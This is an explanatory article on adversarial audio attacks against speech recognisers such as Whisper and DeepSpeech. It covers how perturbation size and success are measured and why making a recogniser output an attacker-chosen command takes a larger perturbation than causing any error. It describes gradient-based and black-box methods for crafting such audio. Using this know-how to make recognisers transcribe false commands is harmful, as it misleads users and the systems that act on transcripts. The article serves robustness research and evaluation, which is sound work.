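# Changing the meaning of speech with small adversarial perturbations

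## How is a small change to a speech recording measured?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants and captioning services depend on it, and nearly all current recognisers are neural networks. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal computed so that adding it to a recording makes the network return different text. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that they could make DeepSpeech, a recogniser of the time, transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose, even clips of classical music that contained no speech. Earlier attacks had produced only phrases that sounded like the original.

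Some attackers want any wrong transcript, while others want one that states something the speaker never said. Researchers run both kinds of attack to test how robust a speech recogniser is, and they usually measure this by the size of the perturbation. The smaller the perturbation needed for the attack to succeed, the less robust the recogniser. Researchers report that size in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same perturbation.

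### From waveform to text

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "turn off the lights". The recording equipment samples the sound pressure 16,000 times a second, the usual rate for speech recognition, producing a list of 32,000 numbers. Carlini and Wagner write this list as a vector x of 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767; other software rescales them to between −1 and 1. The perturbation δ is another list of 32,000 numbers, and the recogniser receives the sum x + δ.

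The first part of the recogniser, the encoder, turns the waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors, called the representation. Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), starts with a spectrogram, which measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers then halve the rate, and a Transformer, a type of network in which every position can draw on every other, produces the final vectors. The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies convolutional layers directly to the waveform, without a spectrogram. Both designs produce about one vector per 20 milliseconds, so the two-second command becomes roughly 100 vectors. Because of the Transformer layers, each vector depends on the whole recording,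 so changing the sound at one moment can alter the vectors for other moments.

The decoder turns the vectors into text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does so frame by frame. For every vector the network gives a probability to each character and to a special blank, and a fixed rule then shortens the result: merge repeated characters, then delete the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". The blank also keeps true double letters apart, so that "aab--b" becomes "abb". Many such alignments lead to the same text, and the probability of a text y is the sum over all of them:

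P(y | x) = Σ P(a₁ | x) · P(a₂ | x) · … · P(a_T | x)

Each factor depends only on the sound, so the character in one frame doesn't influence the character in the next. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets the computer process all frames at once, but that the output stage doesn't model language, so CTC systems often need a separate language model to reach good accuracy. Attackers can also exploit this independence, as Carlini and Wagner did when they made DeepSpeech output a character in every frame, or 50 a second, which is far faster than anyone can speak.

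The other common design generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

After "turn off the", a decoder like Whisper's gives "lights" a high probability partly because of those three words. Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an audio-conditional language model, and they trained it with earlier text from the same transcript as context, hoping it would resolve ambiguous sounds. A perturbation that changes the first word therefore also shifts the probability of every later word, even where the later sounds have hardly changed.

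Both designs are in wide use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks open and commercial recognisers on common test sets. In March 2026, the open models on its list were 32 with token-by-token Transformer decoders, 26 that use CTC, 8 transducers, and 12 with a large language model as the decoder. Transducers advance through the frames as CTC does but also keep track of the text so far. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical model with a large language model as the decoder. A small adaptor feeds the vectors from a frozen audio encoder into the decoder, which began as a text model and does most of the processing of meaning.

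### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Plenty of recorded speech is available, but little of it is transcribed. Pretraining means training a network on a very large general collection of speech, and fine-tuning means adapting that network to a task with less data. Reusing all or part of a pretrained network in a new model is called transfer learning.

Self-supervision is a method of pretraining that needs no transcripts. For wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues mask about half of the time steps in the output of the convolutional layers and train the network to pick out the true content of each masked step from among 100 wrong candidates taken from the same recording. They then add one output layer and fine-tune with CTC to get a recogniser. After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, fine-tuning on only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) gave a word error rate (WER) of 4.8% on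 the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, and 8.2% on the harder part. Both results used a language model to help the decoding. WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken, and insertions can push it above 100%.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaced the multiple-choice task with a simpler one. Short stretches of sound are sorted into clusters, and the network is trained to predict the cluster number of each masked stretch. The first round uses 100 clusters based on basic acoustic features, and later training uses 500 based on the network's own intermediate vectors. In both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the convolutional layers stay frozen during fine-tuning, so two recognisers fine-tuned this way from the same published encoder have identical first layers.

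Whisper was instead trained on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Radford and colleagues argue that self-supervision produces a good encoder but not an equally good decoder, so self-supervised models need fine-tuning before they can transcribe. Whisper can transcribe without fine-tuning, but developers still fine-tune it. Srivastav and colleagues list an average WER of 6.67% for CrisperWhisper, a fine-tuned version, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3. About 32% of the open models on their list use Whisper's encoder or its architecture, and 19% use a self-supervised encoder. A third family, the Conformers, which combine the Transformer with convolutions, has the highest average accuracy.

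### Norms and decibels

Two norms reduce a perturbation of 32,000 numbers to one. The maximum norm is the largest single value, without its sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The Euclidean norm adds up all the values:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

Two changes can have the same Euclidean norm but very different maximum norms. If sample values range from −1 to 1, a faint hiss with a magnitude of 0.001 in each of the 32,000 samples has a Euclidean norm of 0.179. A click that lasts one sample and reaches 0.179 has the same Euclidean norm, but its maximum norm is 179 times that of the hiss.

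Neither number relates the perturbation to the speech it accompanies. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does that, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. Since x and δ have the same number of samples, the ratio of their norms equals the ratio of their average (root-mean-square) amplitudes. For an SNR in decibels, the perturbation has 10^(−SNR/20) times the amplitude of the speech.

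| SNR | Amplitude relative to the speech | Energy relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |
| 35 dB | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 16.3 dB | 15% | 2.3% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |

A drop of 6 dB means the perturbation has about twice the amplitude, and a drop of 20 dB means it has ten times the amplitude. Going from 35 to 16.3 dB therefore makes the perturbation more than eight times as large. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, take 20 dB as a rough threshold for noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB for noise that people do not notice, but warn that human hearing does not follow these norms closely.

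An attack usually works within a perturbation budget, the largest perturbation it may use. Olivier and Raj set one kind of budget separately for each recording. They choose an SNR and compute the bound ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20), so that loud and quiet speakers get the same relative perturbation. (The definition of SNR printed in their paper has the 20 inside the logarithm, but this bound agrees with the formula above.)

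When a single maximum-norm bound is used for a whole test set, the perturbation can be louder relative to the speech in quiet recordings than in loud ones. For example, a perturbation that reaches a bound of 0.001 in every sample has an SNR of 40 dB over loud speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, but only 20 dB over quiet speech with an average amplitude of 0.01. These are the lowest SNRs possible under that bound, and a perturbation that stays below it in most samples has a higher SNR. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), a paper on Whisper, used fixed bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015 and reported corresponding SNRs of 38 and 49 dB "on average". These averages don't show how much louder the perturbation was, relative to the speech, in the quietest recordings. Relative size also matters inside some models. The standard wav2vec 2.0 encoder first rescales every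 waveform to the same variance, which amplifies a quiet recording and its perturbation together.

Decibel values from different papers may not be comparable. Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the speech and report negative numbers, such as −31 dB. Speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, whereas a computed perturbation can stay near its maximum amplitude throughout. If the speech peaks at ten times its average amplitude and the perturbation's amplitude is constant, −31 dB on their scale is an SNR of only 11 dB. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) use a segmental SNR, which averages the decibel values of many short frames. They say it matches human hearing better. Noise in pauses lowers it sharply. If the noise is steady and a recording has an SNR of 40 dB in half of its frames and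 0 dB in the other half, the segmental SNR is 20 dB, while the formula above gives 37 dB.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

Most attacks use gradients to increase the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct transcript. Every step from waveform to text probabilities is differentiable, so a computer can work out whether slightly increasing each of the 32,000 samples would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes δ a little in the direction that raises the loss. If δ then exceeds the budget, a projection brings it back within the limit by clipping every out-of-bounds sample for the maximum norm, or by scaling down the whole perturbation for the Euclidean norm. PGD repeats this process a hundred times or more.

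Run this way, PGD is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong transcript. An exact-sentence attack instead lowers the loss for one sentence chosen in advance, and succeeds only if the model outputs that sentence. Carlini and Wagner's method also adds the size of δ to the quantity it minimises, and tightens the bound each time the model outputs the target. Their objective is still in use, and Pizarro and colleagues apply it to four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper and a CTC model with a wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

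Researchers either limit the size of the perturbation and report how far the WER rises, or set a goal and report the smallest perturbation found that reaches it at a stated success rate. The success rate matters because the average SNR often covers only the successful attacks. When Olivier and Raj attacked the small multilingual version of Whisper with a fixed target sentence, they reported an SNR of 32 dB and a success rate of 52.9%. They used 17 recordings, so the 32 dB is an average over the nine successful attacks.

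### Why a successful attack gives only an upper limit

For each recording, model and goal, there is a smallest perturbation that works. An attack that succeeds at 35 dB proves that this minimum is no larger than 1.8% of the speech, but it may be much smaller. The search improves the perturbation in small steps and stops at the first local minimum it reaches, so it may miss a quieter perturbation elsewhere. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, for example, the mean perturbation on DeepSpeech was −31 dB when the search used CTC's own training loss. That loss can still be lowered by changes to letters that are already right, so Carlini and Wagner wrote another that leaves those letters out. The mean fell to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude, on the same network. Part of this gain depends on the decoding method, because the quieter perturbations were sure to work only with the simplest one, which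 takes the most likely character in each frame.

How far attacks are from finding the smallest perturbation that works is known only for tiny networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and used a formal verification program to find perturbations that are provably the smallest. Under the maximum norm, the program finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's perturbations were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but across all the networks and norms tried, there were many instances where the true minimum was 30 or 40% lower than the attack's result. This kind of verification reached networks of a few hundred nodes, while the largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion parameters. Methods that prove a weaker lower limit work on larger networks,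 but on small image classifiers, the limits in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) were mostly 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the perturbations attacks found.

A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because a different attack may give a different result. Olivier and Raj compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes the sound in sequence, and found that which type was more robust depended on the attack. Under untargeted PGD, the Transformers were more robust. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which aims for an exact sentence, the Transformers produced the chosen sentence every time, at 37 and 40 dB. The two LSTM models produced it in 66% and 91% of cases, and only with much louder perturbations, at 14 and 23 dB. The attacks have different goals, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone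 who had run only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Olivier and Raj suspect that some of the apparent robustness of deep encoder-decoder models comes from gradients that mislead the attack's search.

Tests of Whisper nearly gave a false result of this kind. Olivier and Raj found that the standard exact-sentence attack worked poorly because the first token of the output was unusually hard to change. When they doubled that token's weight in the loss, the attack succeeded on more than half of the recordings for every version of the model.

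One working perturbation is enough to show that a small change can mislead a model on a given recording. Failed attacks can't prove that a large change is necessary, because an untested attack might succeed with a smaller one. Any claim that pretraining makes attacks harder is therefore limited by the strength of the attacks tested.

### What the attacker can see

All of these gradient searches require white-box access, meaning the attacker can use the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. Anyone has such access to a model with published weights, such as Whisper. Under black-box access, the attacker can only submit recordings and observe the outputs. The attacker can then use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by its effect on the output, and recombines the best. Olivier and Raj tried this on seven recognisers with an average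 SNR of 20 dB and the easy goal of causing any wrong transcript, and the WER rose by only about 7 to 20 percentage points. With gradients, they made five of the same seven models output a chosen sentence on every recording they tried, at an SNR of 32 dB or higher. The genetic search did less damage despite its easier goal and louder perturbations, so its result is weak evidence of how small a perturbation would have been enough.

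An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model whose gradients are available, then submit the altered recording to the target model. Transferability is the degree to which the perturbation also misleads the target model. If it does not mislead the target, the two models differ in some way that affects whether that perturbation works, but a search on the target itself might still have found a smaller perturbation that succeeds.

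## When has an attack changed the meaning of speech?

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, even one that preserves the speaker's meaning. Suppose someone says "do not open the valve" and a perturbation makes the recogniser return "don't open the valve". The transcript is wrong, but its meaning is the same. Another perturbation might produce gibberish, or an order to open the valve. The table gives an example of each of five outcomes, with its WER against the spoken words.

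| Outcome | Possible output | WER |
|---|---|---|
| The error keeps the meaning | don't open the valve | 40% |
| The meaning is destroyed | dune oat pen of all | 100% |
| Any other meaning replaces it | do now open the valve | 20% |
| A chosen meaning replaces it (the attacker wants the valve opened) | go ahead and open the valve | 60% |
| The output is a chosen sentence, word for word ("open the valve") | open the valve | 40% |

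The gibberish in the second row is the result of a meaning-destroying attack. The last three rows show meaning-changing attacks, because the output is coherent but isn't what the speaker said. A new meaning counts as chosen if the attacker wanted it beforehand, so "Do now open the valve" would also be a chosen meaning if the attacker had set out to get the valve opened. An exact-sentence attack targeting "open the valve" would fail if it produced "go ahead and open the valve", although both sentences would have the same effect on a person who obeyed them.

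### Word error rate and meaning

WER does not track these outcomes. "Do now open the valve" reverses the instruction with one wrong word out of five, a WER of 20%. "Don't open the valve" keeps the meaning but has a WER of 40%, because the contraction counts as one substitution and one deletion. "Open the valve" also has a WER of 40%, though it means the opposite. Some evaluation software expands contractions before counting, which lowers the WER of "don't open the valve" to 0% but doesn't change the other rows. A WER of 100% is also ambiguous, since "she paid for our lunch" would score the same as the gibberish.

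Ordinary recognition errors also show a mismatch between word error rate (WER) and change in meaning. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded talk where the speaker said "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One recogniser dropped "not" and had a WER of 8.33%. Another kept it but inserted "uh, well" at the start, and had a WER of 16.67%. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) compares two transcripts of "set an alarm for 7 am". "Set a alarm for 7 am" and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" each have one wrong word out of six, but only the second changes the meaning.

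Gu and colleagues also estimated how much of a recogniser's error rate comes from errors that matter. They used a large language model to label each difference between the transcript and the true text as consequential or inconsequential, given the surrounding sentences. About 31% of the wrong words were in passages labelled consequential for Doubao Filetrans, a closed-source recogniser, and about 66% for Whisper v3. Two recognisers with the same WER could therefore differ by a factor of two in the errors that affect meaning. These recordings contained no adversarial perturbations, and the proportion could be different under attack.

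Measuring WER against the attacker's target instead of the original words does not solve the problem, because an output can have the target's meaning but use different words. If the target is "shame on you" and the output is "you should be ashamed of yourself", the attacker has got the intended meaning, but the WER is 200%. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reject WER for this reason in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*.

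### Sentence embeddings

The most common alternative uses a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two vectors:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. SemDist, the measure that Kim and colleagues tested, is 1 minus this similarity, usually multiplied by 1,000. BERTScore, a related measure, pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

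Embeddings handle spelling and contractions well but negation badly. Replacing "I'm eagerly waiting" with "I am eagerly waiting" gives a WER of 66.67% but a SemDist of only 3.14. For negation, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example that uses SONAR, a sentence-embedding model. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one had "may very well be available" and the other "may be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, so no threshold on this score could accept the first pair as equivalent and reject the second. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), another embedding model, GTE-large, also placed an answer very close to its negation. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity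 is based mainly on topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

Kim and colleagues report a SemDist of 0.7 for "set a alarm" and 38.0 for "cancel an alarm", so SemDist correctly ranks the second error as worse. But they also found that users regarded transcripts with a SemDist of about 50 as good enough. If both figures come from the same version of SemDist (they tested four), a transcript that changes "set" to "cancel" would count as good enough. They also report a SemDist of 375 for replacing "news" with "morning" in "I've seen that in the news before", almost ten times the figure for "cancel an alarm", though the error is much less consequential.

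### Entailment, intent and translation

An entailment score is an estimate, from a language model trained on pairs of sentences, of the probability that one sentence follows from the other. It should handle negation better than an embedding does, because a sentence and its negation contradict each other. But checking only whether the original entails the transcript can miss lost information. "The pump and the valve are leaking" entails "the valve is leaking", so this check accepts a transcript that has dropped the pump. On a strict logical reading, "three people were hurt" also entails "two people were hurt". Checking both directions catches these cases. Commands and questions are a more basic problem, because entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false. A model will still return a score for a command such as "open the valve", which is neither.

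Liu and colleagues used both embedding similarity and entailment to judge their attack on speech translation. Their five target sentences include "Are you insane?" and "Don't waste my time anymore." They asked ChatGPT-4 for six paraphrases of each target and used the lowest score among them as the threshold. The test therefore tolerates rewording, but this procedure does not check whether the threshold excludes similar sentences with different meanings. The examples they print contrast paraphrases with unrelated sentences. "Shame on you" has an embedding similarity of 0.56 with "Have you no shame?" and 0.05 with "The bus is running late today." A harder comparison would be "Shame on me", which shares most of the target's words but blames the speaker.

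For voice assistants, researchers can measure intent accuracy, which is the share of transcripts that a second program assigns to the right category, such as "create alarm" or "play music". Kim and colleagues used 351 categories and 10,000 commands with an average length of 2.4 words. Intent accuracy misses a change from "set an alarm for 7 am" to "set an alarm for 11 am", or from "call Anna" to "call Hannah", because the category stays the same. Kim and colleagues also used a stricter score that requires details such as times and names to match. Gu and colleagues object that any score of this kind misses changes to information that the task does not need, and dictation or captioning may have no fixed list of tasks. Intent accuracy can also make gibberish look like a changed instruction, because a program without a category for unintelligible input assigns it to some command.

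Translation-based scores compare a translation of the transcript with a translation of the true words. Translation often removes differences of form, so "Do not open the valve" and "don't open the valve" can both become "Öffnen Sie das Ventil nicht" in German. But comparing the translations can still confuse a change of wording with a change of meaning. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the words and short word sequences that the two texts share and lowers the score of texts that are too short. When it counts only single words and pairs, "Öffnen Sie jetzt das Ventil" ("open the valve now") scores 0.63 against that German sentence, while "Das Ventil nicht öffnen", another correct way to forbid opening the valve, scores 0.64. BLEU normally counts sequences of up to four words, but this does not make it sensitive to which word has changed. Scores based on embeddings depend less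 on exact wording but can again miss negation.

### Comparing the measures with human judgement

Several studies have tested these measures on ordinary transcription errors. HATS is a French data set of 900 sentences, each with two faulty transcripts. At least five people chose the better transcript of each sentence. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each measure gave the better score to the transcript that people had chosen unanimously. WER did so in 62.5% of cases, character error rate, which counts letters instead of words, in 74.8%, and SemDist in 88.8%. WER does poorly partly because it often gives both transcripts the same score.

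They also tried to turn SemDist into an error count by counting the words one would have to correct before the score became acceptable. At the best threshold they found, this count agreed with people in only 67.9% of cases. They conclude that people care more about how serious the errors are than how many there are, and they know of no acceptability threshold that holds for all readers and contexts.

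In English the gap between the measures is smaller. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 comparisons of transcripts of read audiobooks. WER agreed with unanimous choices in 75.47% of cases and character error rate in 86.28%. The best version of SemDist did slightly better than character error rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. But character error rate does not measure meaning. The reversed valve instruction would score as almost perfect, because "not" and "now" differ by one letter.

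Human judgement has its own weaknesses. The annotators in the English study often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Sharma and colleagues discarded the comparisons without a unanimous choice, so the agreement rates describe the clearer cases. Annotators also had to judge several qualities at once, picking the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. An annotator who put fluency first could choose "do now open the valve" over "do not oven the valve", even though the first reverses the instruction.

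A preference between two faulty transcripts does not show whether either one changed the meaning. Gu and colleagues tested that more directly. Five annotators labelled 300 errors from each of two data sets as consequential or not, and the majority decided. With the threshold that suited it best on the same data, BERTScore found 91% of the consequential errors, but only 21.4% of the errors it flagged were consequential. Flagging every error would have worked about as well, since annotators considered roughly 30% of the sample consequential. Similarity measures can thus be good at ranking two transcripts but nearly useless for deciding whether a particular error changed the meaning, which is the task that matters for counting successful attacks.

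Large language models did better. When one judged each error directly, 76.4% of the errors it flagged were consequential, and it found 73.1% of all consequential errors. Giving it Gu and colleagues' structured list of questions and ten sentences of context on either side raised these figures to 85.7% and 83.0%, though it still missed about one consequential error in six. Whether an error is consequential also depends on context. Someone who reads a whole talk may work out that a "not" is missing, but a single spoken command has no surrounding text that would reveal the omission.

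That study labels both destroyed and replaced meaning as consequential, so its labels do not separate the two. Other rating scales come closer to doing so. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models sort transcripts into "identical", "useful", "bad" and "incomprehensible". GPT-4.1 agreed with 94% of unanimous human choices between pairs of French transcripts in the HATS dataset, the best result in their study. But HATS has no human labels for the four categories, so they could check the sorting only against SemDist, which is itself based on embeddings. The scale also has no obvious place for a successful meaning change. "Bad" means that the meaning is partly altered and some content remains understandable, but every word of "do now open the valve" is understandable.

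Kim and colleagues did collect human ratings on a similar scale, from people who listened to the recordings. The options were "exact match", "useful", "wrong" and "nonsense", and the last two correspond roughly to replaced and destroyed meaning. They numbered the ratings from 0 to 3, with nonsense as the worst, and over about 71,000 ratings found a correlation of 0.36 with WER and 0.59 with the best version of SemDist. That order may suit a study of user satisfaction, but a measure of meaning-changing attacks should rank "wrong" as worse than "nonsense", because nonsense alerts the reader to an error and a plausible false instruction does not.

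To count successful meaning changes, evaluators must judge separately whether each output is coherent and whether it conveys something the speaker did not say. If the attacker specified a meaning in advance, evaluators must also judge whether the output conveys that meaning. A language model can make some of these judgements if people check a sample of them.

### Three uses of "semantic attack"

Researchers use the term "semantic attack" for quite different things. Liu and colleagues call an attack semantic because of its goal, which is to make a translation system output a particular meaning, such as an insult, in several languages. They accept different wordings of that meaning.

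Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, use "semantic" to describe the part of the model they disrupt. Their attack, T-SemAttack, pushes the encoder's representation of the altered recording away from that of the original, without aiming for a particular output. They measure the damage mainly by word error rate (WER) and treat a higher WER as a sign that more of the content is corrupted. Some of their results exceed 100%, which suggests that the meaning was destroyed, but WER alone cannot confirm that. They also report that systems understand commands and answer questions less well after the attack. Those results show that information was lost, but not whether a coherent false meaning replaced it.

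In Yu, Chang and colleagues' *SMACK*, "semantic" refers to the properties of speech that the attacker alters. The usage comes from image research, where adding glasses or a beard to a face is a semantic change, unlike changing scattered pixels. The equivalent in speech is changing the prosody, which includes intonation, rhythm and syllable length. SMACK does this so that a recogniser returns different words while people hear the original ones. Yu and colleagues exclude replacing a word with a synonym, even though that would preserve the meaning, because listeners must hear the same words. A semantic attack in this sense could aim for any wrong transcript, a chosen meaning or an exact sentence, so the term does not indicate which of the five outcomes the attack achieves.

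### What people must still hear

What people hear matters for every meaning-changing attack, including those that add a perturbation δ. The recogniser must output something coherent that the speaker did not say, and people who hear x + δ must still understand what the speaker did say. If they also hear "do now open the valve", the recogniser has made no mistake, because the attacker has changed the words in the recording. If they can no longer make out any words, the recogniser's output doesn't conflict with anything they hear.

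Neither a transcript of the original recording nor a rating of sound quality can establish this condition. The transcript contains no information about how the altered version sounds, and a noisy recording may be intelligible while a clean one may contain a different word. Zhang and colleagues asked twenty listeners to rate how well the altered speech matched a written sentence, and T-SemAttack received an average of 4.32 out of 5. However, people find words easier to recognise in noise once they have read them, so the listeners might have understood less without the text. A stricter test would be to have people who have seen neither the original sentence nor the attacker's target write down what they hear. For the valve instruction, the result would depend on whether they heard "not" or "now". The two words begin with the same sound, so a perturbation that makes the recogniser mistake one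 for the other might also mislead some listeners.

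## Why does a chosen meaning need a larger perturbation than a wrong transcript?

Suppose someone says "do not open the valve" and a perturbation makes the recogniser return "open the valve". If the attacker chose that sentence in advance, they have achieved four goals: the transcript is wrong, it has a coherent meaning that the speaker did not express, that meaning is the one the attacker chose, and the wording matches the chosen sentence exactly. If the perturbation makes the recogniser return "dune oat pen of all" instead, the attacker has achieved only the first goal.

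An attacker who accepts any wrong transcript can use every perturbation that would work for an attacker who wants a particular sentence, and many others. This is the basic reason a chosen meaning tends to need a larger perturbation. How much larger depends on the sentence, the recording and the recogniser.

### Nested goals

Let S be the set of transcripts that count as success. For a given recording, model and norm, define

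m(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the transcript of x + δ belongs to S

If S lies inside a larger set T, every perturbation that succeeds for S also succeeds for T, so m(S) can't be smaller than m(T). For the four goals, this gives

m(exact sentence) ≥ m(chosen meaning) ≥ m(any new meaning) ≥ m(any wrong transcript)

Within any given perturbation budget, the number of recordings in a test set on which an attacker could produce a chosen meaning is at most the number on which they could produce a wrong transcript.

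The inequalities allow ties. If the quietest perturbation that causes any error happens to turn "not" into "now", giving the speech a new meaning takes no larger a perturbation than causing a wrong transcript. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that destroy meaning. Gibberish and coherent false statements are both wrong transcripts, but neither set contains the other, so we can't tell by logic alone whether destroying a meaning takes a smaller perturbation than replacing it.

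We also can't tell from this argument how large the gaps are. Since m(S) equals the minimum perturbation for the easiest sentence in S, a small perturbation can achieve a broad goal only if it can produce at least one sentence in S. Suppose the attacker wants the valve opened. If "open the valve" is easier to produce than any paraphrase, accepting other wordings doesn't lower the minimum. If "go ahead and open the valve" is easier to produce, accepting it lowers the minimum by the difference between the two.

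The order holds for the smallest perturbations that exist, but a search may not find them. If an exact-sentence attack succeeds at 35 dB and an untargeted search on the same recording returns a louder perturbation, the untargeted search did not find the quietest one.

A weak search can also make a narrow goal look harder than it is. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech without using its gradients, combining a genetic algorithm with rough gradient estimates. The targets were random two-word phrases, and the model returned the exact target for 35% of the recordings. The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals, which corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB if the noise is unrelated to the speech. Carlini and Wagner used gradients on the same 100 recordings and reached every target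 they tried, so most of the failures were probably due to the search rather than the network.

Taori and colleagues also reported an average similarity of 89.25% between output and target, and argued that a near miss can count as a success because people and machines tolerate typos. But they divided the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript, not the length of the target. If the original had 50 characters, 89.25% would mean about five wrong characters, roughly half the length of a typical two-word target.

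### The Carlini and Wagner objective

To search for an exact sentence t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The first term, the squared Euclidean norm, penalises loud perturbations. The second contains ℓ, the loss on the target sentence, which in the basic version is the CTC loss, −log P(t | x + δ). This loss is 4.6 when the model gives the target a probability of 1%, 0.7 at 50% and 0 at 100%. The constant c sets how much weight the loss gets relative to loudness. If c is too small, the search ends with a quiet perturbation that does not produce the target, and if c is too large, the perturbation is louder than necessary.

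The constraint limits the peak of the perturbation, relative to the peak of the speech, to at most τ, which the program lowers after each success. Carlini and Wagner put the Euclidean norm in the sum and limited the peak separately, because a search that minimises the peak directly often oscillates around a solution without settling.

An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong transcript, and with the simplest CTC decoding, changing one frame can be enough. A targeted attack has to produce the right character or blank in every frame to get its exact sentence. Some characters are also harder to produce than others, and a single loss weight c has to be large enough for the hardest one. Carlini and Wagner's improved attack therefore gave each frame of the target its own weight, so that easy characters didn't receive more perturbation than they needed.

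They also tried to reach the target in one step, by moving every sample by the same amount in the direction given by the gradient. This caused wrong transcripts but did not produce a chosen phrase. The loss on the phrase fell at first, then levelled off well above the value needed. The chosen phrase was therefore too far from the original recording to reach by following the initial gradient, and only a search that recomputed the gradient many times found it.

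### From similar-sounding phrases to any phrase

A year earlier, *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) had attacked a similar recogniser with much less control over the output. WER changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The paper's method creates one by multiplying WER by a smooth factor based on the difference between the model's scores for two transcripts. In untargeted attacks at the smallest budget tested, the WER was 2.3 times as high as with the CTC loss, and about 100 listeners could hardly tell the altered recordings from the originals.

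When Cisse and colleagues tried to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, the output moved towards that target only if the target sounded like the original. One recording said "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", and the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness". The recogniser returned "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". The attack destroyed the original meaning without producing the target, which was not a coherent sentence itself. When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on the image models they had tested.

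Carlini and Wagner removed that restriction in 2018, at least for DeepSpeech. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten incorrect sentences at random and made DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as each one. Their results show how much the size of the perturbation depends on the goal.

| Goal | Mean peak of the perturbation relative to the original | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No transcript at all | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |
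| A chosen sentence, improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| A chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| A chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |

Silencing the recogniser destroys the meaning of the speech, since the output conveys nothing. It needed less than a fifth of the amplitude of the −31 dB perturbation for a chosen sentence. But the search for silence used a frame-by-frame loss, like the improved loss that reached −38 dB for a chosen sentence, so −38 dB is the fairer comparison. Silence still needed a perturbation at least 7 dB quieter than that, or less than half the amplitude.

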